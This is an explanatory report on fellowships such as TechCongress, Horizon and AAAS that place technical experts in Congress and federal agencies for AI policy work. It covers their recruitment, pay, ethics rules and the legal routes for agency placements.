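# Fellowships that place technical experts in the US government to build capacity for AI policy

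## Why Congress and federal agencies borrow technical staff

Technology policy fellowships place engineers, scientists and other specialists in government offices or think tanks for a fixed term, usually a year or two, and an outside organisation usually pays for them. Fellows work under the staff of their host office, which in government may be a congressional office, a committee or a federal agency. These fellowships long predate the present interest in AI. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society in Washington, has funded fellows for about 50 years and in 2023 placed more than 270 scientists and engineers across Congress and the agencies, according to *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023).

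Two younger programmes are the best known in AI policy. TechCongress has sent 130 technologists to Capitol Hill since 2016, according to its *About us* page. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies in Congress, agencies and think tanks. It has a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), an announcement for the 2027 class. The case for both programmes rests on the claim that the government employs too few people who can answer technical questions.

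### Who advises a member of Congress

A member's closest advisers are the personal office staff, who work for that member alone. A chief of staff runs the office, and a legislative director oversees the policy work. Under the director, legislative assistants each cover a set of subjects, follow the related bills, recommend votes and prepare the member for hearings, according to Heritage Action's *Meet your Member of Congress Staff*.

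Congressional offices are small. A representative has 14 staff on average and a senator 30, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Capitol Hill staff 101*, and a House member may not employ more than 18. The House Chief Administrative Officer's *Feasibility of adjusting statutory limit on number of employees of member office* (2021) estimated that seven of a typical House member's staff work in the district, where much of the job is helping constituents. That leaves about seven people in Washington, including the chief of staff, to cover taxes, farming, defence, health and everything else Congress votes on. Each policy aide therefore covers many subjects and is an expert on almost none.

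As of October 2026, Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...*, had found no House member who appeared to employ an aide solely for AI, though Rep. Nathaniel Moran of Texas was about to hire one. Moran told Irwin that every other office assigns AI questions to someone who also has other duties. Irwin's finding covers only people whom House members employ directly, not staff of senators or committees, or fellows paid by someone else.

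Committee staff specialise more than personal aides because they work for a committee that writes and revises bills in a given field. The majority party hires most of them. Irwin writes that technical knowledge in Congress tends to start with committee aides, who prepare briefings for the committee's members, and that personal aides then interpret these briefings and fit them to their own member's priorities. Members who don't sit on the relevant committee have less direct access to this knowledge.

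Both draw on the support agencies, which serve the whole of Congress. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes background reports, the Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills will cost. The law requires their staff to be nonpartisan, and aides of both parties rely on them. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) cites research in which even the most ideological aides trusted these agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics.

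Congress has cut its specialised staff. Between 1985 and the mid-2010s, the Congressional Research Service lost 29% of its staff and the Government Accountability Office 41%, according to *State of the Congress* (Goldschmidt, 2017). House committees lost half of their staff and Senate committees a fifth, and in 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment. Total House staff grew from 8,831 in 1977 to 9,247 in 2023, according to *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023). But staff shifted from committees to members' personal offices, where jobs reward breadth. Goldschmidt also found no position in a personal or committee office with a median tenure above four years.

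### The bill that led to TechCongress

In 2013 the House was about to vote on the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, a bill to let companies and the government exchange data about cyberattacks. Travis Moore, legislative director to Rep. Henry Waxman of California, had to recommend a vote. Moore needed to know what counts as personally identifiable information, and what it would mean for a company or the Department of Homeland Security to anonymise it. Moore found nobody on the congressional staff who could answer these fairly basic questions and asked a technology company's lobbyist instead, as Moore (2021) recalled in *Professionalizing & Enriching the Congressional Internship and Fellowship Experience*, testimony to a House committee. The lobbyist had an interest in the answers, because the bill dealt with data that such companies hold. The situation "made me deeply uncomfortable",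 Moore told Bordelon.

Moore launched TechCongress in October 2015 with the Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America. Roll Call's *Bridging Technology and Policy, One Fellow at a Time* (2015) gives a slightly different origin, naming surveillance by the National Security Agency as the subject that exposed the same lack of technical expertise. By 2021, Moore's best estimate was that fewer than twenty of the nearly 3,500 legislative staff in Congress had a background and training in technology. Moore's organisation exists to fill that gap, but there would still be a shortage even if the true number were several times higher.

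Moore attributed the shortage of technologists in Congress more to how people get hired there than to a lack of willing candidates. Most aides come in through campaigns, personal connections or an unpaid internship followed by a salary of perhaps $28,000. Moore got a first internship through a father who had worked in the Senate. An engineer ten years into a career has no obvious way in. Yet 865 technologists had applied to TechCongress over the previous year, some willing to take six-figure pay cuts. Pay still limits who comes. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026) points out that many of the people who understand AI best already work for the companies with the most at stake in its regulation, and that Congress could not match their salaries and stock.

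Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, told Transformer that aides now arrive with no instruction except that their boss wants to do something on AI, and company-sponsored briefings largely take the place of independent advice. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (David Moore, 2026) described a group full of lobbyists for OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others that has paid for House and Senate aides to visit San Francisco, Los Angeles and London.

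Unlike in 2013, an aide can now ask a chatbot. Hawkins (2026) reported in *AI use surges among policymakers* that, in a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier and level with experts and web searches. A chatbot could have explained anonymisation to Moore in a minute, which probably weakens the case for using fellows to explain basic terms. It is less help to an aide who must decide whether a lobbyist's account of a bill's effects is true and does not yet know enough to ask hard questions about it.

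### How senior staff rate their access to expertise

Advocates of more expertise most often cite a figure from a 2016 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonpartisan nonprofit that advises congressional offices. The foundation asked senior House and Senate aides how important various conditions were to the working of their chamber and how satisfied they were with each. Of the 184 aides who responded, about 130 answered these questions. Goldschmidt reports that 81% considered access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise within the legislative branch "very important", and 24% were "very satisfied" with it.

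The gap between those two numbers makes the discontent look larger than it was. Another 44% were "somewhat satisfied", and Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem* shows that only 19% were dissatisfied to any degree. The question also covered every subject Congress deals with, so the results aren't specific to technology. Other answers in the same survey were more negative, with only 15% very satisfied with the knowledge and skills of staff and 6% with the time and resources members have to understand policy. If time is scarcer than knowledge, part of a fellow's value is simply that there is another person to do the work.

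There are more recent figures than 24%. The share of "very satisfied" aides was 12% in 2022 and 32% in late 2023, according to The Fulcrum's *Staffers say Congress needs improvement and more bipartisanship*. The rise may be real, since the House had spent several years on internal reform, but only 138 people answered in 2023, a response rate of 5%. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) also excludes neutral and "don't know" answers from its percentages, unlike the earlier report. Excluding them from the 2016 figure would raise it to about 28%, close to the 2023 one. I would not read a trend into these surveys, but they support the weaker claim that most senior aides want better expertise than they have.

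Nobody has surveyed the agencies in a comparable way, and the argument for placing experts there is different. Congress often writes broad instructions into law and leaves agencies to work out the details, so officials have to make many of the technical judgements. Recent Supreme Court decisions have narrowed the agencies' freedom to do this. Kornberg and Kinsella argue that Congress must therefore write more detailed laws, which agencies will still have to apply. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that companies alone cannot govern such technologies and that government struggles to do its part for "lack of access to talent and independent expertise". Both Zwetsloot and Moore were describing a need that their own organisations meet.

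### What a fellowship is supposed to change

According to a Congressional Research Service memo attached to Moore's testimony, fellowships generally go to people with advanced degrees or substantial professional experience, usually carry a salary, and last nine months to a year or more. Interns, by contrast, are often students. A host office therefore gains an experienced specialist it could rarely afford to hire. In the 2016 survey, one House legislative director said that the member wanted experts on most issues but that the office's budget made this impossible.

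TechCongress hopes to give congressional offices lasting technical expertise as well as a year of free help. *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018), an evaluation carried out with its founder, sets out the programme's theory of change, the steps by which it expects a placement to alter the institution. The programme places an expert in an office that lacks one. Over the following months, the office sees how useful that expertise is, perhaps when the fellow catches a false claim by a visiting lobbyist. The office then creates a permanent technology policy post, ideally for the fellow. TechCongress considers conversion, the hiring of a fellow onto the government's own payroll, the clearest form of success.

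The last step is the most doubtful, because a persuaded office still has to find a salary and, in the House, one of its 18 staff positions. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Bordelon that fellowships don't really address the problem because fellows come for a short term and then leave. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation replied, in effect, that Congress was not going to pay for permanent experts soon and that fellowships were a useful stopgap. Both could be right about the present, but they disagree about whether an office that has had a free expert will later pay for one or ask for another free one.

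Fellows can also have lasting influence through the jobs they take after leaving the host office. In 2015 Moore expected most fellows to return to the technology industry and told Roll Call that this would be good, because each side would gain people who understood the other. By 2021 TechCongress was choosing applicants partly for how they planned to use the placement in their careers. Moore said in New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* (2021) that one early fellow had become a deputy assistant secretary at the Commerce Department and another the policy director of the Pentagon's AI centre. As the founder of TechCongress, Moore probably chose its most successful fellows as examples.

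So a fellowship offers one benefit during the placement and another years later. With a fellow down the hall in 2013, Moore could have had an answer before the vote from someone with no company to represent. Speed matters because openings to change policy can appear and close quickly and favour people already in government, according to *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The long-term benefit is a supply of officials who, ten years on, combine technical knowledge with experience of government and are senior enough to use both. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* also takes a long view, advising newcomers to build skills, contacts and a reputation first, even in entry-level jobs that have little to do with AI.

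The value of the slower benefit depends partly on when very capable AI arrives. People with short timelines expect AI that can transform society or automate most research within a few years, while those with long timelines expect it to take decades.

Horizon's 2027 fellows may serve until 2029 and would not have ten years' experience until 2037, counting from their first day. If the most important decisions about advanced AI come before 2030, these fellows will face them as fellows or fairly junior staff, and any who become senior officials will do so after those decisions are made. This timing matters less when an office hires its fellow permanently, because it then has a permanent expert within about two years.

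## From application to a desk in Congress

An engineer who wanted to work in Congress in 2027 had to apply by the summer of 2026. TechCongress took applications until 25 June and Horizon until 30 August. The oldest route, the congressional fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), has no single deadline. AAAS works with about 30 scientific societies, and each sets its own dates, degree requirements and stipend, according to Hobnob Blog's directory *Fellowships and Internships in Washington, DC*.

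### How many fellows each programme places

The AAAS programme started in 1973 with seven fellows in congressional offices, according to AAAS's *Program History*. Most of its fellows now go to federal agencies. AAAS (2026) counted 102 fellows in the executive branch and 38 in Congress in the 2025–26 class of 148. The previous class had 281 members, so the programme shrank by nearly half in a year. The congressional part is more a collection of small schemes than a single cohort. The American Physical Society sends one member a year, according to Cooper's *Now Open* (2025), and the Biophysical Society's *Congressional Fellowship* describes a scheme of the same size. Six of the 38 congressional fellows belonged to a separate AAAS group of AI specialists.

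TechCongress works only with Congress. For January 2026 it advertised up to 20 places, ten in Democratic offices and ten in Republican ones. Sixteen people arrived for orientation, according to TechCongress (2026), and TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists placements for 15 of them. *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan, 2026) puts the total since 2015 at nearly 140, which is consistent with the 123 that TechCongress (2025) reported before this class arrived. The organisation's *About us* page gives 130, which is probably out of date.

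Horizon's published totals count different groups of people. In early 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said in a job advertisement that it had placed more than 80 fellows in full-time positions since 2022 and had another 35 to train and place that year. Its review of 2025 gives a larger figure, "over 150", which Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026) lists under "Fellows Placed". But the Horizon sentence it quotes refers to early- and mid-career professionals whom all of Horizon's programmes together helped to move into technology policy, and some of those programmes serve people who never become fellows.

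The class of 2026 brings Horizon's total from 80 fellows to about 115. Many went to think tanks or agencies rather than Congress, so this total is not directly comparable with TechCongress's. The first class, in 2022, had 15 people across all three kinds of host, according to Open Philanthropy, the foundation that incubated the fellowship before Horizon became a separate nonprofit.

The table below shows the pay that TechCongress and Horizon advertised in 2026 for their next classes. The AAAS range covers the whole programme and comes from *Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Grant*, a copy of AAAS's description on the funding site Grantable.

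| | TechCongress | Horizon | AAAS congressional fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2015 | 2022 | 1973 |
| Latest cohort | 15 placed in 2026, all in Congress | 35 in 2026, across Congress, agencies and think tanks | 38 in 2025–26 |
| Total placed | Nearly 140 | More than 80 before the 2026 class | More than 4,000 alumni, counting all branches of government |
| Yearly pay | $78,000 early-career; $100,600 senior | $78,000 junior; $130,000 standard; $190,000 or more senior | $99,000 to $129,000, though each society sets its own |
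| Term | 10 months early-career; 12 months senior | 6 months junior; 12 months for others; possible second term | 12 months |
| Who decides the placement | Fellow and office, by mutual agreement | Fellow and host, by mutual agreement | AAAS or a society picks the fellow; an office must agree to host |

### Essays, interviews and a work test

TechCongress's early-career track takes people with two to six years of work or graduate study after a first degree, and its senior track takes those with eight or more. Applicants don't need a security clearance or a background in government. TechCongress pays $500 to anyone who nominates a successful candidate from an underrepresented group.

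Applicants write two essays and a memo on a technology policy question, and supply a résumé and two referees, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. They must remove their names from the résumé because the first reviewers read applications without knowing who wrote them. Those who get through have a 20-minute interview and then a 45-minute one, and TechCongress contacts their referees before it makes an offer. The process takes eight to ten weeks. TechCongress looks for both technical ability and skill at explaining technology to people who don't know it.

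Horizon asks applicants to choose at the start between Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. According to its 2027 call, which Binghamton University reposted, it selects fellows using written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Junior fellows, who typically have under three years' full-time experience and no PhD, can go only to think tanks. A recent graduate who wants to work in a congressional office would so have to try TechCongress, which accepts people straight from a master's degree. Horizon has also added a senior level for people with 12 or more years of work experience, including extensive leadership, who might advise a senior decision-maker directly.

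The scientific societies ask for more formal qualifications. The American Physical Society requires a PhD in physics or a related field, or a master's degree and three years of relevant work.

Written applications have become harder to judge. TechCongress allows applicants to use AI, and Khan writes that it can help with brainstorming and editing, especially for the policy memo. Khan also says that selectors notice when a model has written the personal answers. They may notice careless use, but they can't know how many cases they miss. A good memo written at home is now weak evidence that the applicant could write one under pressure in a congressional office, so selectors have to rely more on interviews and references.

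### Who counts as a technologist

In its first few years, TechCongress looked for people with degrees or experience in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Technology policy then spread into housing, health care and other fields, and Khan says the organisation widened its criteria in response. It has since taken journalists, economists, geneticists and public health researchers. For 2026 it invited specialists in climate, digital government services, space and criminal justice. The 2027 call instead lists climate and energy, government innovation, and science and research policy.

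TechCongress hopes to find only one or two fellows from the new fields for each class, but the other places already go to people with varied backgrounds. The biographies in TechCongress' *january 2026 congressional innovation fellows* (2026) introduce six of the 16 fellows as engineers, software developers or data scientists. Three more have a degree in engineering or computer science or are studying for one. The other seven include a researcher who studies how people use software, a former Booz Allen Hamilton associate, a biotech founder who had advised a New York state senator, and two political science graduates. TechCongress asks early-career applicants for "some technical ability" (*the Congressional innovation Fellowship*).

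Whether this weakens the claim to technical expertise depends on how well a fellow's experience fits the subject. Elizabeth Merrigan, one of the political science graduates, led teen content safety for the Facebook app at Meta and now works on online safety, among other things, for Sen. Brian Schatz of Hawaii. Merrigan probably has more to offer on online safety than a cryptographer would. The other political science graduate, Jeremy Yu, advised companies and agencies on modernising their computer systems. Yu works for Rep. Julie Fedorchak of North Dakota on AI and energy, including power transmission, permitting and data centres. Yu's biography lists no earlier work on energy.

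An office can't assume that a TechCongress fellow can check an algorithm or assess a claim about encryption. It has to read the fellow's biography and ask, as it would with any other candidate. The broader definition also makes it harder to measure progress by counting fellows. An economist who takes a fellowship may be very useful without adding to the small number of technically trained staff that Moore estimated in 2021.

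Horizon avoids part of the problem by promising fellows with expertise in a subject rather than a technical profession. Its past fellows include historians, lawyers and doctors, and applicants can show knowledge of AI through coursework, research, policy writing or "deep self-study". The AAAS societies guarantee more academic training, but it may be in geology or biophysics. A physicist or a good journalist can learn the basics of machine learning quickly, but neither starts with the practical knowledge of someone who has built such systems.

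### Training and the search for an office

TechCongress fellows spend their first three weeks in Washington learning how Congress works. In January 2026 they began with the structure of Congress, the jurisdictions of its committees and the path of a bill. The second week covered the memos, letters and hearings that aides work on. Former fellows did some of the teaching. B Cavello, who had worked for Sen. Ron Wyden of Oregon, explained an effort to legislate on algorithmic accountability, and Lacey Strahm, a former fellow at the House Energy and Commerce Committee, explained one on national data privacy. The group also toured the Congressional Research Service. The programme aims to turn specialists into competent aides. It includes discussions with academics, civil society groups and technology companies, but little technical instruction.

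Horizon trains people before they leave their old jobs. According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, its part-time, remote course runs for about ten weeks, from January to March. It covers how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis, and ends with a weekend in Washington. AAAS fellows, including those the partner societies choose, attend a two-week orientation in September.

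Fellows next look for a congressional office or committee to work in, and they largely run the search themselves. TechCongress sets aside weeks four to six for this, though in 2026 the search ran through February and March. It invites interested offices to meet the fellows at a reception on Capitol Hill and then arranges interviews. It also uses its contacts to approach offices that a fellow likes. Some committees that handle classified material may be reluctant to take a fellow without a security clearance.

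Fellows can end up in offices they didn't expect. Victoria Houed applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House, according to *Trading startups for statutes* (QOSHE, 2026), a repost of a Roll Call column.

TechCongress promises to place equal numbers of fellows with each party, and the class of 2026 came close. Eight of the 15 fellows work for Democrats and six for Republicans. The other is helping the House Appropriations Committee modernise its procedures, a post TechCongress lists without a party. Ten fellows work in members' personal offices, split evenly between the House and the Senate, and five work for House committees. Aides in personal offices usually cover many subjects. Stephen Duraiswamy, for example, handles subjects ranging from cybersecurity and space to financial services, natural resources and education for Rep.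 Matt Van Epps of Tennessee.

Horizon matches fellows with hosts in April and May. Fellows decide which hosts to pursue, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews.

Horizon reports a matching rate of nearly 100%, and TechCongress says that no fellow has ever failed to find a placement. TechCongress's list for 2026 is one name shorter than its orientation class, but the missing fellow may have withdrawn. These rates are limited evidence of demand for technical expertise, because hosts pay no salary and have little reason to refuse a capable extra person. Horizon's statement that most fellows receive several offers is better evidence, since hosts still have to provide desk space and a supervisor's time, and can choose someone else.

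Hosts get different amounts of a fellow's time under the two timetables. TechCongress's early-career fellows serve from January to October, but orientation and interviews take at least the first six weeks, so the office gets at most about eight and a half months of work. A senior fellow who stays until December can give it about ten and a half. TechCongress will pay senior fellows for an extra month and early-career fellows for an extra two weeks, but the senior extension is for writing about the experience and looking for a job. Horizon trains and matches fellows before the placement starts, so the host gets the full twelve months. A fellow may then renew for a second term. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that some could spend one year at a think tank and the next in Congress or an agency.

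### Pay, supervision and the end of the term

Pay differs among these programmes more than their similar purposes would suggest. TechCongress (2026) offers senior fellows in its 2027 class $100,600 a year. Early-career fellows get $65,000 for ten months, a rate of $78,000 a year. TechCongress also provides up to $425 a month towards health insurance, $500 for professional clothes, and help with moving, travel and temporary housing.

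Horizon pays its standard fellows $130,000 plus $17,000 in place of benefits. Someone who has just finished a PhD would qualify for that rate at Horizon, but at TechCongress would normally qualify for the early-career rate, which is $52,000 a year lower in base pay.

Zwetsloot argued in 2023 that a fellowship can also pay too much. Horizon wanted people who would later accept a government salary, and a very generous stipend would attract some who wouldn't. Its standard salary was $105,000 at the time and has since risen by 24%. The new senior rate of $190,000 or more may be needed to attract experienced managers from industry, but joining at that rate is weaker evidence that someone would stay in public service at public-sector pay.

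A fellow who comes through a scientific society may depend partly on an employer. Neither IEEE-USA, an electrical engineers' society, nor Congress provides insurance, but many employers continue a fellow's benefits during the year, according to IEEE-USA's *General Information*.

After the match, the host office supervises the fellow. A TechCongress fellow reports to a senior aide, such as the legislative director in a personal office or the staff director of a committee, and follows the same rules as other staff. Horizon also leaves all supervision to the host. TechCongress occasionally asks its fellows to write and speak about their experience, but otherwise it mostly helps them prepare for what they will do after the fellowship. It gathers the class halfway through the term to discuss the job search, and near the end it pays for up to three sessions with a career coach. TechCongress estimates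 that about a third of its fellows stay in government afterward.

TechCongress tells applicants that few fellows get a bill passed and that it judges success more by what they learn and whether they find a direction afterwards. This sounds modest for a programme meant to make Congress more capable, but a member could not legally accept a fellow without this emphasis on learning.

### How an outside body can pay a member's staff

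House rules normally prevent a company or foundation from lending a member an aide. House Rule 24 bans "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that supplements a member's official budget, according to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022). The House adopted the rule in 1977 on the advice of a commission that wanted to keep official and private funds separate. A House ethics panel ruled the same year that free labour was no different from money. The House Ethics Committee still prints a 1990 letter to members that sets out this history.

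Fellowships depend on an exception that lets an office use someone paid by an outside body if the programme is "primarily of educational benefit to the individual" and gives no undue advantage to special interests. In line with this, TechCongress calls its fellowship an educational experience "first and foremost", and Khan describes it as a master's degree in Congress.

Yet the public argument for these programmes is that Congress badly needs the help. A placement can benefit both the fellow and the office, but the exception depends on which benefit is primary, and the manual has no way to measure that. A software developer three years out of university is easier to describe as mainly a student than a senior Horizon fellow with 12 years' experience, whom the programme expects to lead work and advise decision-makers.

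The House defines a fellow as a person in an established mid-career education programme who continues to draw their usual salary from a sponsoring employer. This fits an engineer on leave from a company better than a fellow in a newer programme, such as TechCongress, who has quit a job. But the committee evidently applies the definition loosely, because one of the manual's examples allows a member to host a visiting fellow who has no employer and lives on a stipend from an educational programme.

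The House requires the programme to be independent of any congressional office and the sponsor to be willing to confirm its role in writing. Members may choose their fellows, but neither they nor their staff may raise money for a programme that places people in their own office. Offices must not give a fellow work that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor or the fellow's employer. In another of the manual's examples, a scientist employed by a drug company may spend a year with the Science Committee as long as the scientist does not work on legislation that directly benefits the company. It is much less clear what would count as a benefit to a nonprofit with nothing to sell.

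Enforcement is weak. The manual tells paid fellows to follow the same conduct rules as House employees, including the limits on gifts. But it also says that the House technically cannot enforce its rules against people it does not employ, and recommends that offices get fellows to agree to behave properly. The committee can act against the member instead. In the mid-1990s it faulted a member for using a volunteer as an informal adviser, because the arrangement was not part of a clearly defined educational programme. TechCongress also requires fellows to sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, including through the financial interests of their partners and dependents.

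The Senate regulates fellows more tightly. Under Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, an office may use an outsider full-time for more than 90 days in a year only if that person agrees in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The code then applies to the fellow as if the Senate paid their salary. The fellow's supervisor must also report who pays the fellow and how much at the start of the placement, every quarter, and at the end.

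Highly paid fellows must also disclose their own finances. A guide by the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021) put the threshold for that year at $132,552, which is above TechCongress's current rates and below Horizon's senior rate. Under the guide, the supervising senator, who benefits from the free work, also judges whether a fellowship is mainly educational.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has criticised both chambers. The Senate bars fellows from work related to the interests of the company or industry that funds them, according to POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. But POGO found that about 14% of 442 supervisors' reports that Senate offices filed between April 2016 and July 2018 did not name the source of the fellow's pay, and a similar share left out the amount.

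The House requires no such report, according to POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*. Ten of TechCongress's 15 fellows in 2026 work in the House. TechCongress publishes their names and offices, but another sponsor could keep its list private. Even in the Senate, a report appears to satisfy the rule if it names TechCongress or Horizon as the source of pay, without naming their donors. Federal agencies follow different rules and often borrow outside staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970.

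## Placements in federal agencies

The Commerce Department does much of the work of applying federal law to AI, including controlling exports of advanced chips and helping set technical standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models. Agencies also buy AI systems and need someone who can tell whether a product does what the seller claims. An agency fellow may therefore spend months on one rule, test or contract, while a fellow in a personal office handles many subjects at once.

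Agency placements also depend more on the president than congressional placements do. TechCongress can split its class between the parties, but almost every agency answers to the same administration, which can close a fellow's office or change what it works on.

Security clearances add another delay for jobs that involve classified information. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, puts the usual wait at two to six months or more, and six months is half of a one-year fellowship. Agencies can grant an interim clearance, which lets someone start before the final decision, but LawAI found that they do so unevenly.

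### Borrowing staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets an agency use someone who still works for another organisation. State, local and tribal governments, universities and federally funded research centres can send people, but companies cannot. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* also allows a nonprofit to send people if one of its principal functions is offering advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management.

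The agency that wants to host a fellow decides whether the sponsoring nonprofit qualifies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), it reviews the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, bylaws and proof of tax status. Certification is permanent and other agencies may accept it, according to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. A sponsor may therefore have to persuade only one agency.

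An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. After four continuous years, the fellow must return to the original employer for at least 12 months before taking another assignment. The agency, the sponsor and the fellow sign a written agreement, which OPM does not have to approve. The agency or the sponsor can end the assignment at any time, with 30 days' notice where possible. It ends automatically if the fellow stops working for the sponsor.

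Pay depends on the form of the assignment. The agency can give the fellow a temporary appointment at a federal salary, or take the fellow on "detail", in which case the sponsor continues to pay the fellow and the agency reimburses all, some or none of the cost. If the sponsor's salary is below the normal rate for the work, the U.S. Code entitles the fellow to the difference from the agency. OPM advises that whichever side benefits more should usually bear more of the cost. A fellowship that charges the agency nothing does the opposite, because the sponsor pays for what it presents as a service to the government.

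Two of OPM's conditions fit fellowships poorly. A person must have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the sending organisation before the assignment begins, but Horizon starts paying its fellows a full-time salary only when the placement begins, according to the 2027 call that Binghamton University reposted. The call does not specify the legal authority for its agency placements, so Horizon may use another route or employ these fellows differently.

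OPM also tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on assignment, and not to use the programme to help anyone change careers. Yet helping people change careers is a major purpose of technology fellowships. This is guidance rather than statute, and a former fellow can presumably still apply for an advertised job. But an agency that follows the guidance cannot simply give a good fellow a permanent job, as a congressional office can.

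People on assignment must follow many of the ethics laws that bind federal employees. The U.S. Code treats those from nonprofits and universities the same way as those from state and local governments. The main conflict-of-interest provisions are in title 18, the federal criminal code.

| Section of title 18 | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| 203 | Taking outside pay for representing others in matters that affect the government |
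| 205 | Acting as an agent or attorney for others in such matters |
| 207 | Representing others before the government after leaving it |
| 208 | Working on a matter in which the fellow, close family or a connected organisation has a financial interest |
| 209 | Taking outside pay for government work |

Section 208 is the basic conflict-of-interest law, according to the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), and it treats the finances of a spouse or minor child as the employee's own. It would bar a fellow from working on a contract that could enrich the sponsor. It is much less likely to apply when the sponsor is a nonprofit that has strong views on AI regulation but no money at stake.

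The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) expressly allows sponsors to detail staff to agencies without reimbursement, so Section 209 must allow the sponsor to keep paying a fellow's ordinary salary. The section presumably still bars anyone else from adding to that salary.

### Whether the Act covers Capitol Hill

The IPA does not appear to cover fellows in congressional members' offices or committees, although Politico reported in 2023 that it also covers fellows on Capitol Hill. The U.S. Code defines a federal agency as an executive agency, a military department, a federal court or one of several named bodies. Some of these bodies serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but the definition does not include the House, the Senate, a member's office or a committee.

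The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch to the statutory list. As of June 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations repeated that list without adding any. OPM could have added senators' offices in a separate decision, but they have little in common with the Library of Congress, which is on the list. An expert could probably use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to join the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the Library, but probably not to join a senator's staff.

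Politico's statement therefore appears to be wrong about most congressional fellows. It implies that the criminal laws in the table apply to them, but the IPA does not extend those laws to them. The main safeguards are instead the House and Senate ethics rules, which are enforced less strictly.

### AAAS and Horizon fellows in agencies

AAAS is the larger supplier of agency fellows, with 102 in 2025–26. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research, has hosted more than 395 since 2000. These fellows spend a year or two helping to plan, develop and oversee its programmes. Few appear to work mainly on AI, since around ten of the roughly 55 people on NSF's list of current fellows are in its computing directorate.

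Everyone on that list started in 2023 or 2024, so either NSF took no new fellows in 2025 or nobody has updated the page. AAAS has more reliable figures for the whole programme, which shrank by nearly half that year. Most of the 133 lost places were almost certainly in agencies, because the scientific societies' congressional schemes are too small to have lost that many.

Within weeks, the programme's director, Rashada Alexander, connected its difficulties to the new administration, writing in a message to alumni that spring that changes in the federal government "are affecting our current fellows, incoming cohort, and alumni" (AAAS, 2025). The message does not include the number of placements that agencies cancelled, so the cuts are a likely but unproven cause of the smaller class.

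Horizon's agency programme is smaller, and its fellows are harder to count. Binghamton University lists the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, among the programme's past hosts, but does not say how many fellows agencies have hosted. Horizon had placed about 80 fellows before 2026, including those in agencies.

Horizon has kept its executive-branch track despite the cuts and has added a faster one, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship. The new fellowship aims to place people who already have government or policy experience in executive-branch offices as soon as possible. Applications closed on 22 July 2026. People who applied to the ordinary fellowship that summer would not start until summer 2027. Recruits who know how government works need less training, so the programme can help offices sooner, but it does less to bring new technical people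 into government.

### What the government cut in 2025

The federal government lost more than 300,000 employees in 2025, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reported that the administration pushed out more than 20,000 technologists that year. Few of them would have worked on AI policy, but they included the kind of people agencies need when they buy or test software.

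The Biden administration's campaign to recruit AI specialists had been small by comparison, with one hire for every 80 technologists who left in 2025. At the end of December 2023, OPM let agencies skip some of the usual steps when hiring for certain AI jobs (Government Executive, 2024). According to LawAI, the campaign led to about 250 hires between October 2023 and October 2024.

In February 2025, President Trump also ordered the closure of the Presidential Management Fellows Program, which brought people with advanced degrees into agencies. The programme was not specifically technical, and it was already working poorly. According to LawAI, about half of all finalists in the decade before 2024 never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and slow hiring gave candidates time to go elsewhere. OPM chose 825 finalists in 2024, so at the usual rate, agencies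 lose roughly 400 recruits a year from the closure.

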